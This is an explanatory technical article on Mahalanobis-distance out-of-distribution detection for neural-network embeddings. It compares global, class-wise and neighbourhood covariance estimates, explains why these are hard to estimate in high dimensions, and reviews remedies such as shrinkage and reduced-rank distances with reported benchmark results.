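# Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection: global and local covariance estimates

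## How the detector works and which covariance it can use

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier with ten categories will assign one of them to any image, even one of an eleventh kind of object, often with high confidence. An OOD detector works beside the classifier and scores how anomalous each input is. If the score is too high, the system can decline to answer, move to a safe state or ask a person to look at the input (Müller and Hein, 2025, *Mahalanobis++*).

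An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, distinguish far-OOD inputs, which differ from the training data in both content and style, from near-OOD inputs, which resemble it and are much harder to detect. Images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset are far-OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories.

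A Mahalanobis detector works on embeddings rather than raw pixels or words. An embedding is the vector of numbers that a network computes for an input at an intermediate layer, usually the one just before the class scores. In common image models it has 768 or 1,024 entries. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the detector and argued for using embeddings instead of the network's output probabilities, because those probabilities can be high even for an abnormal input if it lies far from the boundary between two classes. Distance-based detection is based on the idea that OOD samples "should lie far from the training samples in the embedding ..." (*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, 2023). What counts as far depends on how widely the training embeddings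 spread in each direction, which a covariance matrix describes.

### The distance

Take a cloud of training embeddings with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an embedding $z$ from the cloud is

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

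With a single coordinate, $D^2$ is $(z-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, the squared number of standard deviations between the point and the mean. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) describes the general distance as the number of standard deviations from the mean, extended to many dimensions. Papers on OOD detection usually drop the square root and call $D^2$ itself "the Mahalanobis distance". This doesn't change how inputs are ranked, because the square root preserves their order.

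A small example shows what the matrix does. Let the mean be $(0,0)$ and let

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, so the cloud is a long ellipse along the diagonal. The points $a = (3,3)$ and $b = (3,-3)$ are both at Euclidean distance $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ from the mean, but the formula gives $(45 - 72 + 45)/9 = 2$ for $a$ and $(45 + 72 + 45)/9 = 18$ for $b$. If the cloud is Gaussian, the formula gives at least 2 for about 37% of its points and at least 18 for about one in 8,100.

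Neither coordinate of $b$ is unusual by itself. Each is 3 units from its mean, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, and many ordinary points are further away. The combination is rare, and the score reflects this only through the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$. If those entries are set to zero, both points have the same score, $18/5 = 3.6$.

The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ give a second way to write the distance. They are the perpendicular axes of the ellipse, $u_1, \dots, u_d$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data along axis $u_i$. Let $y_i = u_i^\top(z-\mu)$ be the point's displacement along that axis. Since $\Sigma^{-1}$ has the same axes with eigenvalues $1/\lambda_i$, the distance becomes a plain sum:

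$$D^2(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

In the example, the long axis runs along $(1,1)$ with variance 9, and the short axis runs along $(1,-1)$ with variance 1. Point $a$ lies on the long axis, so its score is $18/9 = 2$, while point $b$ lies on the short axis and scores $18/1 = 18$. Ren and colleagues interpret each term as a separate one-dimensional Mahalanobis distance.

Dividing each $y_i$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ turns the ellipse into a circle with variance 1 in every direction. Statisticians call this step whitening. After it, $D^2$ is the squared Euclidean distance from the centre, and $a$ lies at distance 1.4 while $b$ is still at 4.2. Whitening is also useful outside the detector. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), which finds defects in industrial images, whitens the embeddings of image patches with a single covariance matrix and then runs a nearest-neighbour search among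 them.

In the eigenvector form, $y_i^2$ averages exactly $\lambda_i$ over the data that $\Sigma$ describes, so every term averages 1, whatever the variance along its axis. With 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance of an ID point therefore averages 1,024, and the axes with the least variance contribute as much to that total as the axes with the most. But a step of fixed length adds far more to the score along a low-variance axis, and *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) starts its analysis from this point. If one axis has variance 100 and another 0.001, the same step adds 100,000 times as much along the second. For the same reason, an error in a small eigenvalue has a large effect on the score.

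### The standard detector

A classifier's training data usually form several clouds, one per class, so the detector needs several means. The version that most papers take as the baseline gives each class its own mean and all of them one covariance matrix. *MahaVar* (2026) still states it in that form. Write $z_i$ for the embedding of training input $i$, $y_i$ for its class label, $N_c$ for the number of training inputs in class $c$, $C$ for the number of classes and $N$ for the total number of inputs. The procedure is then:

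1. Run all the training inputs through the finished network and keep their embeddings. The network's weights do not change.
2. Average the embeddings of each class to get its mean, $\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$.
3. Subtract from each embedding the mean of its own class, pool the remainders from all classes, compute their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and invert it.
4. For a new input with embedding $z$, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest: $s(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$.
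5. Compute the same score for ID inputs that played no part in steps 1 to 3, and choose a threshold that accepts most of them, typically 95%. Flag any input whose score exceeds it.

Because step 4 takes the minimum distance, an input passes if it is near any one class, even if it does not look like the average training input.

The threshold comes from held-out data because the means and covariance matrix were estimated from the training points, which therefore tend to lie closer to the means than new ID inputs do. A threshold set on the training points would reject more than the intended 5% of new ID inputs. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the threshold is the 950th score in ascending order. This empirical threshold does not require the embeddings to be Gaussian. If the embeddings of a class were exactly Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, their squared distances from that mean would follow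 a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and a table would supply a cutoff, but real embeddings do not meet these conditions.

Lee and colleagues reversed the score's sign and reported it as a confidence, so high values mean ID. They also changed each input slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class before scoring it, and combined scores from several layers of the network using learned weights. According to Müller and Hein, the field has since settled on using only the embedding before the class scores.

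*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, from pytorch-ood, an open-source Python library of OOD detectors, implements the whole method in a short program. It sums the products in step 3 without dividing by $N$, adds $10^{-6}$ to each diagonal entry before inverting, and halves the final distance. The missing division and the halving only multiply all the scores by a constant, so the ranking of inputs stays the same, but a threshold copied from another implementation would be meaningless. The code selects the nearest class, but the formula in the library's documentation lacks a minus sign inside the maximum and, read literally, selects the farthest.

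### Reading AUROC and FPR95

Researchers evaluate a detector by scoring ID and OOD test inputs and measuring how well the scores separate the two sets. Two metrics are the most common in the literature.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen ID input. A useless detector has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one 100%. A value below 50% means that the detector ranks OOD inputs as more normal than ID ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so computing it requires no threshold.

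FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means "accepted as ID". Lower is better, and a detector that scored inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%. If a detector with an FPR95 of 30% receives 1,000 ID inputs and 1,000 OOD inputs, it wrongly rejects 50 of the ID inputs and wrongly accepts 300 of the OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues instead report the share of OOD inputs rejected at the same threshold, which here would be 70%.

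AUROC and FPR95 can rank two detectors differently. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, whereas FPR95 uses a single threshold, set by the highest-scoring ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs that fall below it. A detector that gives very high scores to a small group of unusual ID inputs can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95.

### Four covariance matrices

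Step 3 above is a choice, and there are at least three alternatives to it.

The **shared covariance** is the matrix of the standard detector:

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

The subscript stands for "within", since the matrix describes variation within classes. Using this matrix means treating the classes as ellipsoids of the same size, shape and orientation that differ only in their centres.

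The **total covariance** ignores the labels and measures all embeddings from one overall mean $\mu_0$:

$$\Sigma_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\mu_0)(z_i-\mu_0)^\top.$$

A detector that uses only the covariance of the whole training set computes one distance, to $\mu_0$, and takes no minimum over classes. It assumes that the training data form a single ellipsoid. Estimating this covariance requires no class labels. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses it for that reason, with a small constant added to the diagonal.

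The **class covariance** describes one class only:

$$\Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

When each class has its own covariance, each is still an ellipsoid but has its own shape. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) and *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (2022) both start from this version of the detector. Müller and Hein note that the shared covariance is the average of the class covariances, each weighted by its share of the data: $\Sigma_W = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\Sigma_c$. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) describes a continuum between the two versions, estimating a covariance for each class but pulling all of them towards a common one. As the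 pull grows without limit, the model becomes the shared-covariance model, and as it weakens, the class estimates become effectively independent.

When each class has its own covariance matrix, the class nearest to a point by Mahalanobis distance may not be the one under which the point has the highest density. The log density of a Gaussian is $-\tfrac12 D^2 - \tfrac12\log|\Sigma|$ plus a constant, where the determinant $|\Sigma|$ is a measure of the cloud's volume. If all classes share $\Sigma$, the determinant term is the same for each, so the nearest class also gives the highest density. If one class has mean 0 and variance 1 and another has mean 20 and variance 100, a point at 2 has a squared distance of 4 from the first and 3.24 from the second. The second class is therefore nearer, although the point's density is about seven times as high under the first. Unless the score includes the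 determinant, a diffuse class makes a wide region look normal.

The **neighbourhood covariance** does without classes in another way. For a new input $z$, find the nearest training embedding $\hat z$, collect the $k$ training embeddings nearest to $\hat z$, and measure their spread around it:

$$\Sigma_{\hat z} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\mathrm{NN}_k(\hat z)}(z_j-\hat z)(z_j-\hat z)^\top.$$

The distance then runs from $z$ to $\hat z$. *Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio* (Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses this construction. It assumes that the data lie near a manifold, a possibly curved surface of lower dimension than the embedding space, and that each small patch of it is close to flat. Within a patch, the variance should be large along the surface and small at right angles to it, so a step off the surface increases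 the distance more than a step along it. With about ten neighbours in 768 dimensions, however, the paper keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Doing the same in the two-dimensional example above made $a$ and $b$ indistinguishable, because a diagonal matrix can capture a patch's orientation only to the extent that the patch lines up with the coordinate axes.

Papers use different terms for these covariances, and the same term can have more than one meaning. "Global" can refer to the total covariance or to the shared one, and "local" to one class's covariance or to a neighbourhood's. "Class-conditional" usually means only that the means differ by class, so the formula is the safer way to tell which covariance a paper uses.

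| Wording | Where | What the matrix is |
|---|---|---|
| "global" covariance | Barkley and colleagues | total |
| "global" covariance, "global variance" | Müller and Hein | total in the first phrase, shared in the second |
| "global class covariance" | *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* | one per class, pooled over image positions |
| "class" as the subscript of Σ | Barkley and colleagues | shared |
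| "class-conditional covariance estimates" | Janiak and colleagues | shared, which they elsewhere call "tied" |
| "local covariance matrix" | Ahmadian and colleagues | neighbourhood |
| "local Gaussian classifiers" | *Mahalanobis PatchCore* | one per position in the image |

An exact identity connects the total and shared matrices. Split each deviation from the overall mean into two parts, $z_i - \mu_0 = (z_i - \mu_c) + (\mu_c - \mu_0)$, and multiply out. The cross terms vanish, because deviations from a class mean sum to zero within the class, which leaves

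$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B, \qquad \Sigma_B = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top.$$

The total covariance is the sum of the shared within-class covariance and the between-class covariance, which measures the spread of the class means. The between-class covariance has rank at most $C-1$ for $C$ classes. With ten classes and 1,024 dimensions, the class means vary around $\mu_0$ in at most nine dimensions. In every direction perpendicular to those, the total and shared covariances give the same variance.

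An example with two equally large classes in the plane illustrates the difference. Their means are $(-4,0)$ and $(4,0)$, and each has variance 1 in every direction. Then $\Sigma_W$ is the identity matrix, and $\Sigma_T$ has variance 17 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. The last column below is the relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues, which is the distance to the nearest class under $\Sigma_W$ minus the distance to the overall mean under $\Sigma_T$.

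| Point | Shared | Total | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), the centre of a class | 0 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| (4, 4), directly above a class | 16 | 16.94 | −0.94 |

Under the total covariance, the empty gap between the classes scores as the most normal place in the plane. Under the shared covariance, the gap and the point above the class are both four standard deviations out. The relative distance flags the gap but gives the point above the class the same score as the class centre, because the two classes do not differ vertically and the subtraction cancels the vertical part of the distance.

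## Why covariance is hard to estimate in high-dimensional embeddings

A covariance matrix in $d$ dimensions has $d$ variances and $d(d-1)/2$ covariances, for a total of $d(d+1)/2$ free parameters. With $d = 768$, that is 295,296. A class with 1,300 training images provides 1,300 embeddings of 768 entries each, or about a million measurements, which is 3.4 per parameter of its class covariance. A shared covariance pooled over 1,000 such classes has about 3,400 per parameter. This difference matters because errors in the smallest variances have the largest effect on the distance.

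### When the matrix has no inverse

The covariance estimate from $n$ embeddings is a sum of $n$ terms of the form $(z_i-\hat\mu)(z_i-\hat\mu)^\top$, where $\hat\mu$ is the sample mean. Each term describes spread along a single line, so the sum covers at most $n$ directions. The deviations from the sample mean add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others and the rank of the matrix is at most $n-1$. For example, three points in ordinary space always lie in a plane, and they show no spread at right angles to it, whatever the shape of the population they came from.

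If the number of samples $n$ is no larger than the dimension $d$, at least one direction has an estimated variance of exactly zero. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, which the Mahalanobis distance requires. *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic* (Hartlap, Simon and Schneider, 2006) proves this limit for astronomers, who need the same inverse to fit models to survey data. With $N$ training embeddings in $C$ classes, a shared covariance has rank at most $N - C$, because estimating each class mean removes one dimension. A neighbourhood covariance estimated from ten neighbours in 768 dimensions has zero estimated variance in at least 758 directions.

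### How sampling spreads the eigenvalues

With more samples than dimensions, the sample covariance matrix has an inverse, but that inverse can still be badly wrong. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. By chance, a finite sample will vary a little more in some directions and a little less in others. The first eigenvector is the direction in which the sample varies most, and the last is the direction in which it varies least, so the largest eigenvalue tends to be above 1 and the smallest below 1.

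Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, give this an exact form. Let $S$ be the sample covariance, $\hat\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues, $\lambda_i$ the true eigenvalues and $m$ the mean of the true ones. Then

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat\lambda_i-m)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\lambda_i-m)^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\|S-\Sigma\|^2,$$

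where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries divided by $d$. The sample eigenvalues have the right mean on average, but they scatter around it more than the true ones do, and the excess scatter equals the expected error of the whole matrix. The largest come out too large and the smallest too small.

The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, describes how widely the sample eigenvalues spread when $n$ and $d$ are both large. If every true variance is 1 and $\gamma = d/n$ is below 1, they fill the interval from $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ to $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$. For 1,300 samples in 768 dimensions, $\gamma$ is 0.59 and the interval runs from 0.054 to 3.13. In the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, the estimate is about a nineteenth of the true variance, so a step adds about nineteen times what it should to the squared distance. A step in the direction with the largest eigenvalue adds less than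 a third of what it should.

Real embeddings have very unequal variances, but the same estimation error occurs. Whitening with the true covariance turns any Gaussian cloud into the equal-variance case, so the interval gives the range of the ratio between estimated and true variance. With 1,300 samples, the estimate is too small by a factor of almost 19 in some direction, whatever the true covariance matrix is.

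### A worked case with 768 dimensions

Errors in a covariance estimate bias its inverse even when they average to zero. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) explains this with a single variance. Because $1/x$ is convex, underestimating the variance raises its reciprocal by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the true variance is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the estimate is right on average, but its reciprocal averages 1.33 instead of 1.

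For Gaussian data the corresponding result for matrices is exact. Let $S$ divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which makes it unbiased. Then, as long as $n > d+2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[S^{-1}\right] = \frac{n-1}{n-d-2}\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

With $n = 1{,}300$ and $d = 768$ the factor is $1299/530 \approx 2.45$. A new point of the same class has an average squared distance of

$$\left(1+\frac1n\right) d\;\frac{n-1}{n-d-2} \approx 1{,}884$$

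from the class mean, where the small term $1/n$ allows for the error in the mean itself. With the true mean and covariance it would be 768.

The training distances do not reveal this. Whenever $S$ is invertible, the average squared distance of the training points is exactly $(n-1)d/n$ (here 767.4), whether or not the data are Gaussian. A training average close to $d$ is therefore no evidence that the covariance is accurate.

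The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes, still with 768 dimensions. The last row is for 1,000 classes of 1,300 samples each, pooled on the assumption that all the classes have the same covariance.

| Samples | Estimated variance as a share of the true one | Inflation of the inverse | Average squared distance of a new point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.006 to 3.70 | 6.92 | 5,317 |
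| 1,300 | 0.054 to 3.13 | 2.45 | 1,884 |
| 5,000 | 0.37 to 1.94 | 1.18 | 908 |
| 50,000 | 0.77 to 1.26 | 1.02 | 780 |
| 1,300,000 (pooled) | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1.0006 | 769 |

### Which errors harm detection

Inflating every Mahalanobis distance by the same factor does not by itself harm detection, because the ranking stays the same and a threshold set on held-out data rises with the scores. Hartlap and colleagues remove the bias by multiplying the inverse of the sample covariance matrix by $(n-d-2)/(n-1)$. Cosmologists still use this correction, as *Denoising clustering covariance matrices with Rotational Invariant Estimators* (2026) describes, but it would not change the AUROC or FPR95 of a detector with one covariance matrix.

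*Putting the Precision in Precision Cosmology* (2012) gives both the bias and the scatter of the inverse covariance, and no constant factor can remove the scatter. It gives some directions too much weight and others too little, which makes the distances of ordinary inputs more variable. With the true covariance, the squared distances of new ID points in the example have a standard deviation of about 39. Inflation alone would raise this to 96, but the actual figure is about 150. The squared distance added by a modest displacement of fixed size grows only by the inflation factor of 2.45. For large $n$ and $d$, the gap between ID and OOD scores, measured in standard deviations, is therefore multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, which is 0.64 for 1,300 samples and 0.92 for 5,000.

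Unequal class sizes cause problems when each class has its own covariance. In the table, a new member of a class with 900 samples lies at an average squared distance of about 5,300 from its own mean, while a member of a class with 1,300 samples lies at about 1,900. No single threshold suits both, and taking the minimum distance over classes favours the larger class simply because it has more samples. The correction factor helps here because it differs between the classes, but it can't remove the noise, which is far worse in the smaller class.

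A threshold set on training data would reject nearly all new ID points. The squared distances of the 1,300 training points have a mean of 767 and a standard deviation of about 25, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them is near 809. New ID points have a mean squared distance of 1,884, with a standard deviation of 150.

### Simulations and early networks

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc measured these effects in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (2022). They drew training and test points from the same Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction, and estimated the mean and covariance from the training points. With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 samples, roughly matching one CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet-101 network, they concluded that the detector could recognise an OOD input only if its unsquared distance exceeded 62. With the true covariance, ID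 points would lie at about 45. Increasing the sample to 20,000 lowered the threshold to 50. A robust estimator designed to resist outliers widened the gap between training and test points.

In a second simulation, they moved the centre of the OOD cloud 8 units away and measured how well the distances separated it from the in-distribution test points. Their statistic rose from 39 with 5,000 samples to 154 with 50,000, mostly because the test set also grew tenfold and the statistic, which divides by standard errors, increases with the number of test points. They attributed the rise to a better covariance estimate. Adjusted for test-set size, the two values correspond to an AUROC of about 71% and 75%, and a detector using the exact covariance would reach only about 76%. A shift of 8 units adds 64 to the squared distance, but in 2,000 dimensions the squared distances of ordinary points already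 have a standard deviation of about 63. The main obstacle at this shift is therefore the number of dimensions, and estimation error makes detection somewhat worse.

The same simulations also show why a full covariance is worth estimating. When half of the 2,000 features had a correlation of 0.5 in the ID data and none in the OOD data, the statistic for 20,000 samples rose from 95 to 1,278. Across these features, the ID data have a variance of only 0.5 in 999 directions, while the OOD data have a variance of 1 there, which adds about 1,000 to the squared distance of OOD points.

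A third experiment compared the shared-covariance detector with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours and does not estimate covariance. With two classes of 1,000 samples each in 2,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to about 50%, while the local outlier factor's stayed above 80%. This sample size is close to the worst for the Mahalanobis detector. The covariance matrix estimated from 2,000 samples and two class means has rank at most 1,998, so it is just short of invertible and its smallest non-zero eigenvalues are extremely small. With 10,000 samples per class, the two methods' AUROCs were much closer.

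For trained networks, Maciejewski and colleagues first compared the distances of training and test images using the same kind of statistic. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the statistic was 40.1 with class covariances, 8.8 with the shared covariance, and 8.9 with plain Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance does not use covariance, so the gap between training and test distances that remained with the shared covariance probably arose because the network had been fitted to its training images.

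They then measured out-of-distribution detection, and the table below gives the results as AUROC in percent. The diagonal version keeps only the variance of each coordinate within each class.

| ID data and network | OOD data | Euclidean | Diagonal | Shared | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | SVHN | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 |
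| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | SVHN | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.4 |

No version was best everywhere, and sampling error does not predict their order in the table. The shared covariance was estimated from 50,000 images and was the worst choice in both near-OOD tests. In the CIFAR-100 network, each class covariance was estimated from only 500 images in 1,664 dimensions, so it had no ordinary inverse, yet the class covariances still did better than the shared one on near-OOD inputs. This is weak evidence because there was only one network per dataset, but it suggests that a precise estimate of the shared covariance is not necessarily useful.

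### Remedies

Most remedies keep the eigenvectors of $S$ and change the weight of each direction in the distance. In the eigenvector form, the plain detector multiplies the squared displacement $y_i^2$ by $1/\hat\lambda_i$.

A ridge term is a small constant $\varepsilon$ added to every diagonal entry before inversion. It raises each eigenvalue by $\varepsilon$, so no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$. pytorch-ood adds $10^{-6}$ to a sum that it does not divide by the number of samples, so with 50,000 samples the ridge amounts to only $2\times10^{-11}$ on the scale of the covariance. A ridge this small can keep the inversion from failing, but it does almost nothing to reduce estimation error.

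The pseudo-inverse takes the reciprocal of every non-zero eigenvalue, so a direction with a tiny estimated variance gets an enormous weight. Directions with zero estimated variance get a weight of zero. The resulting distance therefore misses an OOD input that differs from the training data only in directions where the sample happened to show no spread. Hartlap and colleagues tested the pseudo-inverse with 60 observations of up to 240 variables. Once the number of variables passed the rank limit, the bias depended on the true covariance, which is unknown in practice. They strongly advise against using the method in that range.

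A diagonal covariance leaves only $d$ variances to estimate. With 1,300 Gaussian samples, each estimate has a standard error of about 4%. However, as in the two-dimensional example, the distance no longer detects unusual combinations of coordinates.

Shrinkage replaces $S$ by a weighted average of itself and a simpler matrix. The usual target is $mI$, the identity matrix scaled to the average variance:

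$$S_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\, m I, \qquad m = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}.$$

Every eigenvalue moves towards the mean by the same proportion. Ledoit and Wolf derive the weight $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix. It is $\beta^2/(\alpha_0^2+\beta^2)$, where $\beta^2$ is the expected squared error of $S$ and $\alpha_0^2$ is the squared distance between the true covariance and the target. A noisy sample calls for strong shrinkage, and so does a true covariance that is already close to the target. Both quantities depend on the unknown covariance, but the data supply estimates of them:

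1. Centre the embeddings, so that $S$ is the average of the $n$ matrices $x_k x_k^\top$, and compute $m$.
2. Compute $\|S-mI\|^2$, which estimates the sum $\alpha_0^2+\beta^2$.
3. Estimate $\beta^2$ as one would estimate the error of any average: take the mean of $\|x_kx_k^\top-S\|^2$ and divide it by $n$.
4. Divide the result of step 3 by the result of step 2, cap the ratio at 1 and use it as $\alpha$.

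Ledoit and Wolf prove that an estimated shrinkage weight $\alpha$ does as well as the optimal one in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow together. However, they measure the squared error of the covariance matrix, which depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, while a detector uses the inverse, so its distances depend mostly on the small ones. If the average variance is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a direction with a true variance of 0.001 ends up with about 0.101. Its weight in the distance falls from 1,000 to about 10, and the detector loses most of its sensitivity in that direction. The same correction is right when a low estimated variance is a sampling accident.

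With a single covariance matrix, shrinkage gives exactly the same ranking as a ridge term of matching size. Dividing $S_\alpha$ by $1-\alpha$ leaves $S$ plus a ridge of $\alpha m/(1-\alpha)$, and the division only rescales the distances. For such a detector, the Ledoit–Wolf method is therefore a way to choose the ridge automatically. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, transform the eigenvalues nonlinearly instead of moving them all towards their mean by the same proportion. Linderman and colleagues use a prior over class covariances to shrink each class's covariance towards a common matrix instead of the identity.

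The last remedy is to keep only the $k$ directions with the most variance and drop the rest. The table compares the weights for directions with estimated variances of 1, 0.01 and 0, given an average variance of 1, a ridge of 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a cut-off between 0.01 and 1.

| Method | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 | Variance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inverse | 1 | 100 | undefined |
| Ridge term | 0.91 | 9.1 | 10 |
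| Shrinkage | 1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Dropping directions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge terms and shrinkage give the most weight to directions in which the training data do not vary, while dropping those directions gives them no weight. The better choice depends on whether OOD inputs tend to differ from the training data in those directions. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021) argue in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* that they do.

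### Tests of the remedies on small samples

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, studied chatbots that have to recognise requests outside their known categories, or intents. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional embeddings, on only five examples per intent. On the ROSTD dataset, this left 60 examples to estimate the covariance from, and the detector had an AUROC of 85.0% and an FPR95 of 75%. With the same fine-tuned model but a covariance computed from about 30,000 examples, AUROC rose to 98.9% and FPR95 fell to 5%. The embeddings already separated the known intents from other requests, but the first covariance estimate was too poor for the detector to make full use of that separation.

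Their AUROC curve rises steeply up to about 400 examples and only slightly after that. They blame the missing inverse for part of the failure, but the covariance matrix has no inverse at 400 examples either, because its rank is at most 399 out of 768. More likely, the informative variation of these embeddings lies in a few hundred directions at most, and the detector works once the sample covers them.

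The researchers then compared four estimators that use only the few available examples, repeating each test 20 times with new samples. Their formula starts all four from the total covariance, although they measure distances to class means. The table gives the AUROC in percent with five examples per intent. The last column is a baseline that uses the classifier's highest class probability instead of a distance.

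| Dataset | Examples | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.1 |

With 60 examples or fewer, any of the three corrections gains between 8 and 24 points, lifting the detector from well below the baseline to slightly above it. The choice among the three hardly matters, because they differ by half a point or less, while results on these datasets varied by about three points between repetitions. The diagonal matrix does as well as the others, presumably because 15 or 60 examples provide very little information about 295,000 covariances. On CLINC150 with ten examples per intent (1,500 in total), the uncorrected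 estimate matches shrinkage at 96.1% and beats the diagonal matrix (95.7%).

Shrinkage does not always make a visible difference. Doorenbos and colleagues applied automatic shrinkage to the total covariance of features from an image network they did not retrain, and found that it had little effect on overall performance.

### Dropping directions when samples are plentiful

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, drop low-variance directions from the shared covariance. Their method, short for "reduced-rank Mahalanobis distance", chooses the number of directions by a fixed rule and needs no OOD examples:

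1. Compute the shared covariance and sort its eigenvalues from largest to smallest.
2. Find the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ eigenvalues hold 95% of the total variance.
3. If the $k$-th eigenvalue is less than 1% of the largest, raise $k$ until the kept directions hold 99%. Otherwise keep the 95% cut-off.
4. Score inputs with the usual distance to the nearest class mean, summing only over the first $k$ directions.

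The reduced distance was tested on the image embeddings of three CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, without fine-tuning. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and MIDOG, a set of breast-cancer microscopy images. Each model and dataset had a near-OOD and a far-OOD test, for a total of 24 comparisons. The reduced distance had a higher AUROC than the plain one in 22 comparisons, an equal AUROC in one and a lower AUROC in one. Its FPR95 was better in 20, equal in one and worse in three.

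Most of the gains were small. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MIDOG, AUROC never rose by more than about one point. On ImageNet, it rose by 2 to 3 points for near-OOD inputs and by 5 to 8 points for far-OOD inputs. The largest gain was from 82.8% to 90.6%.

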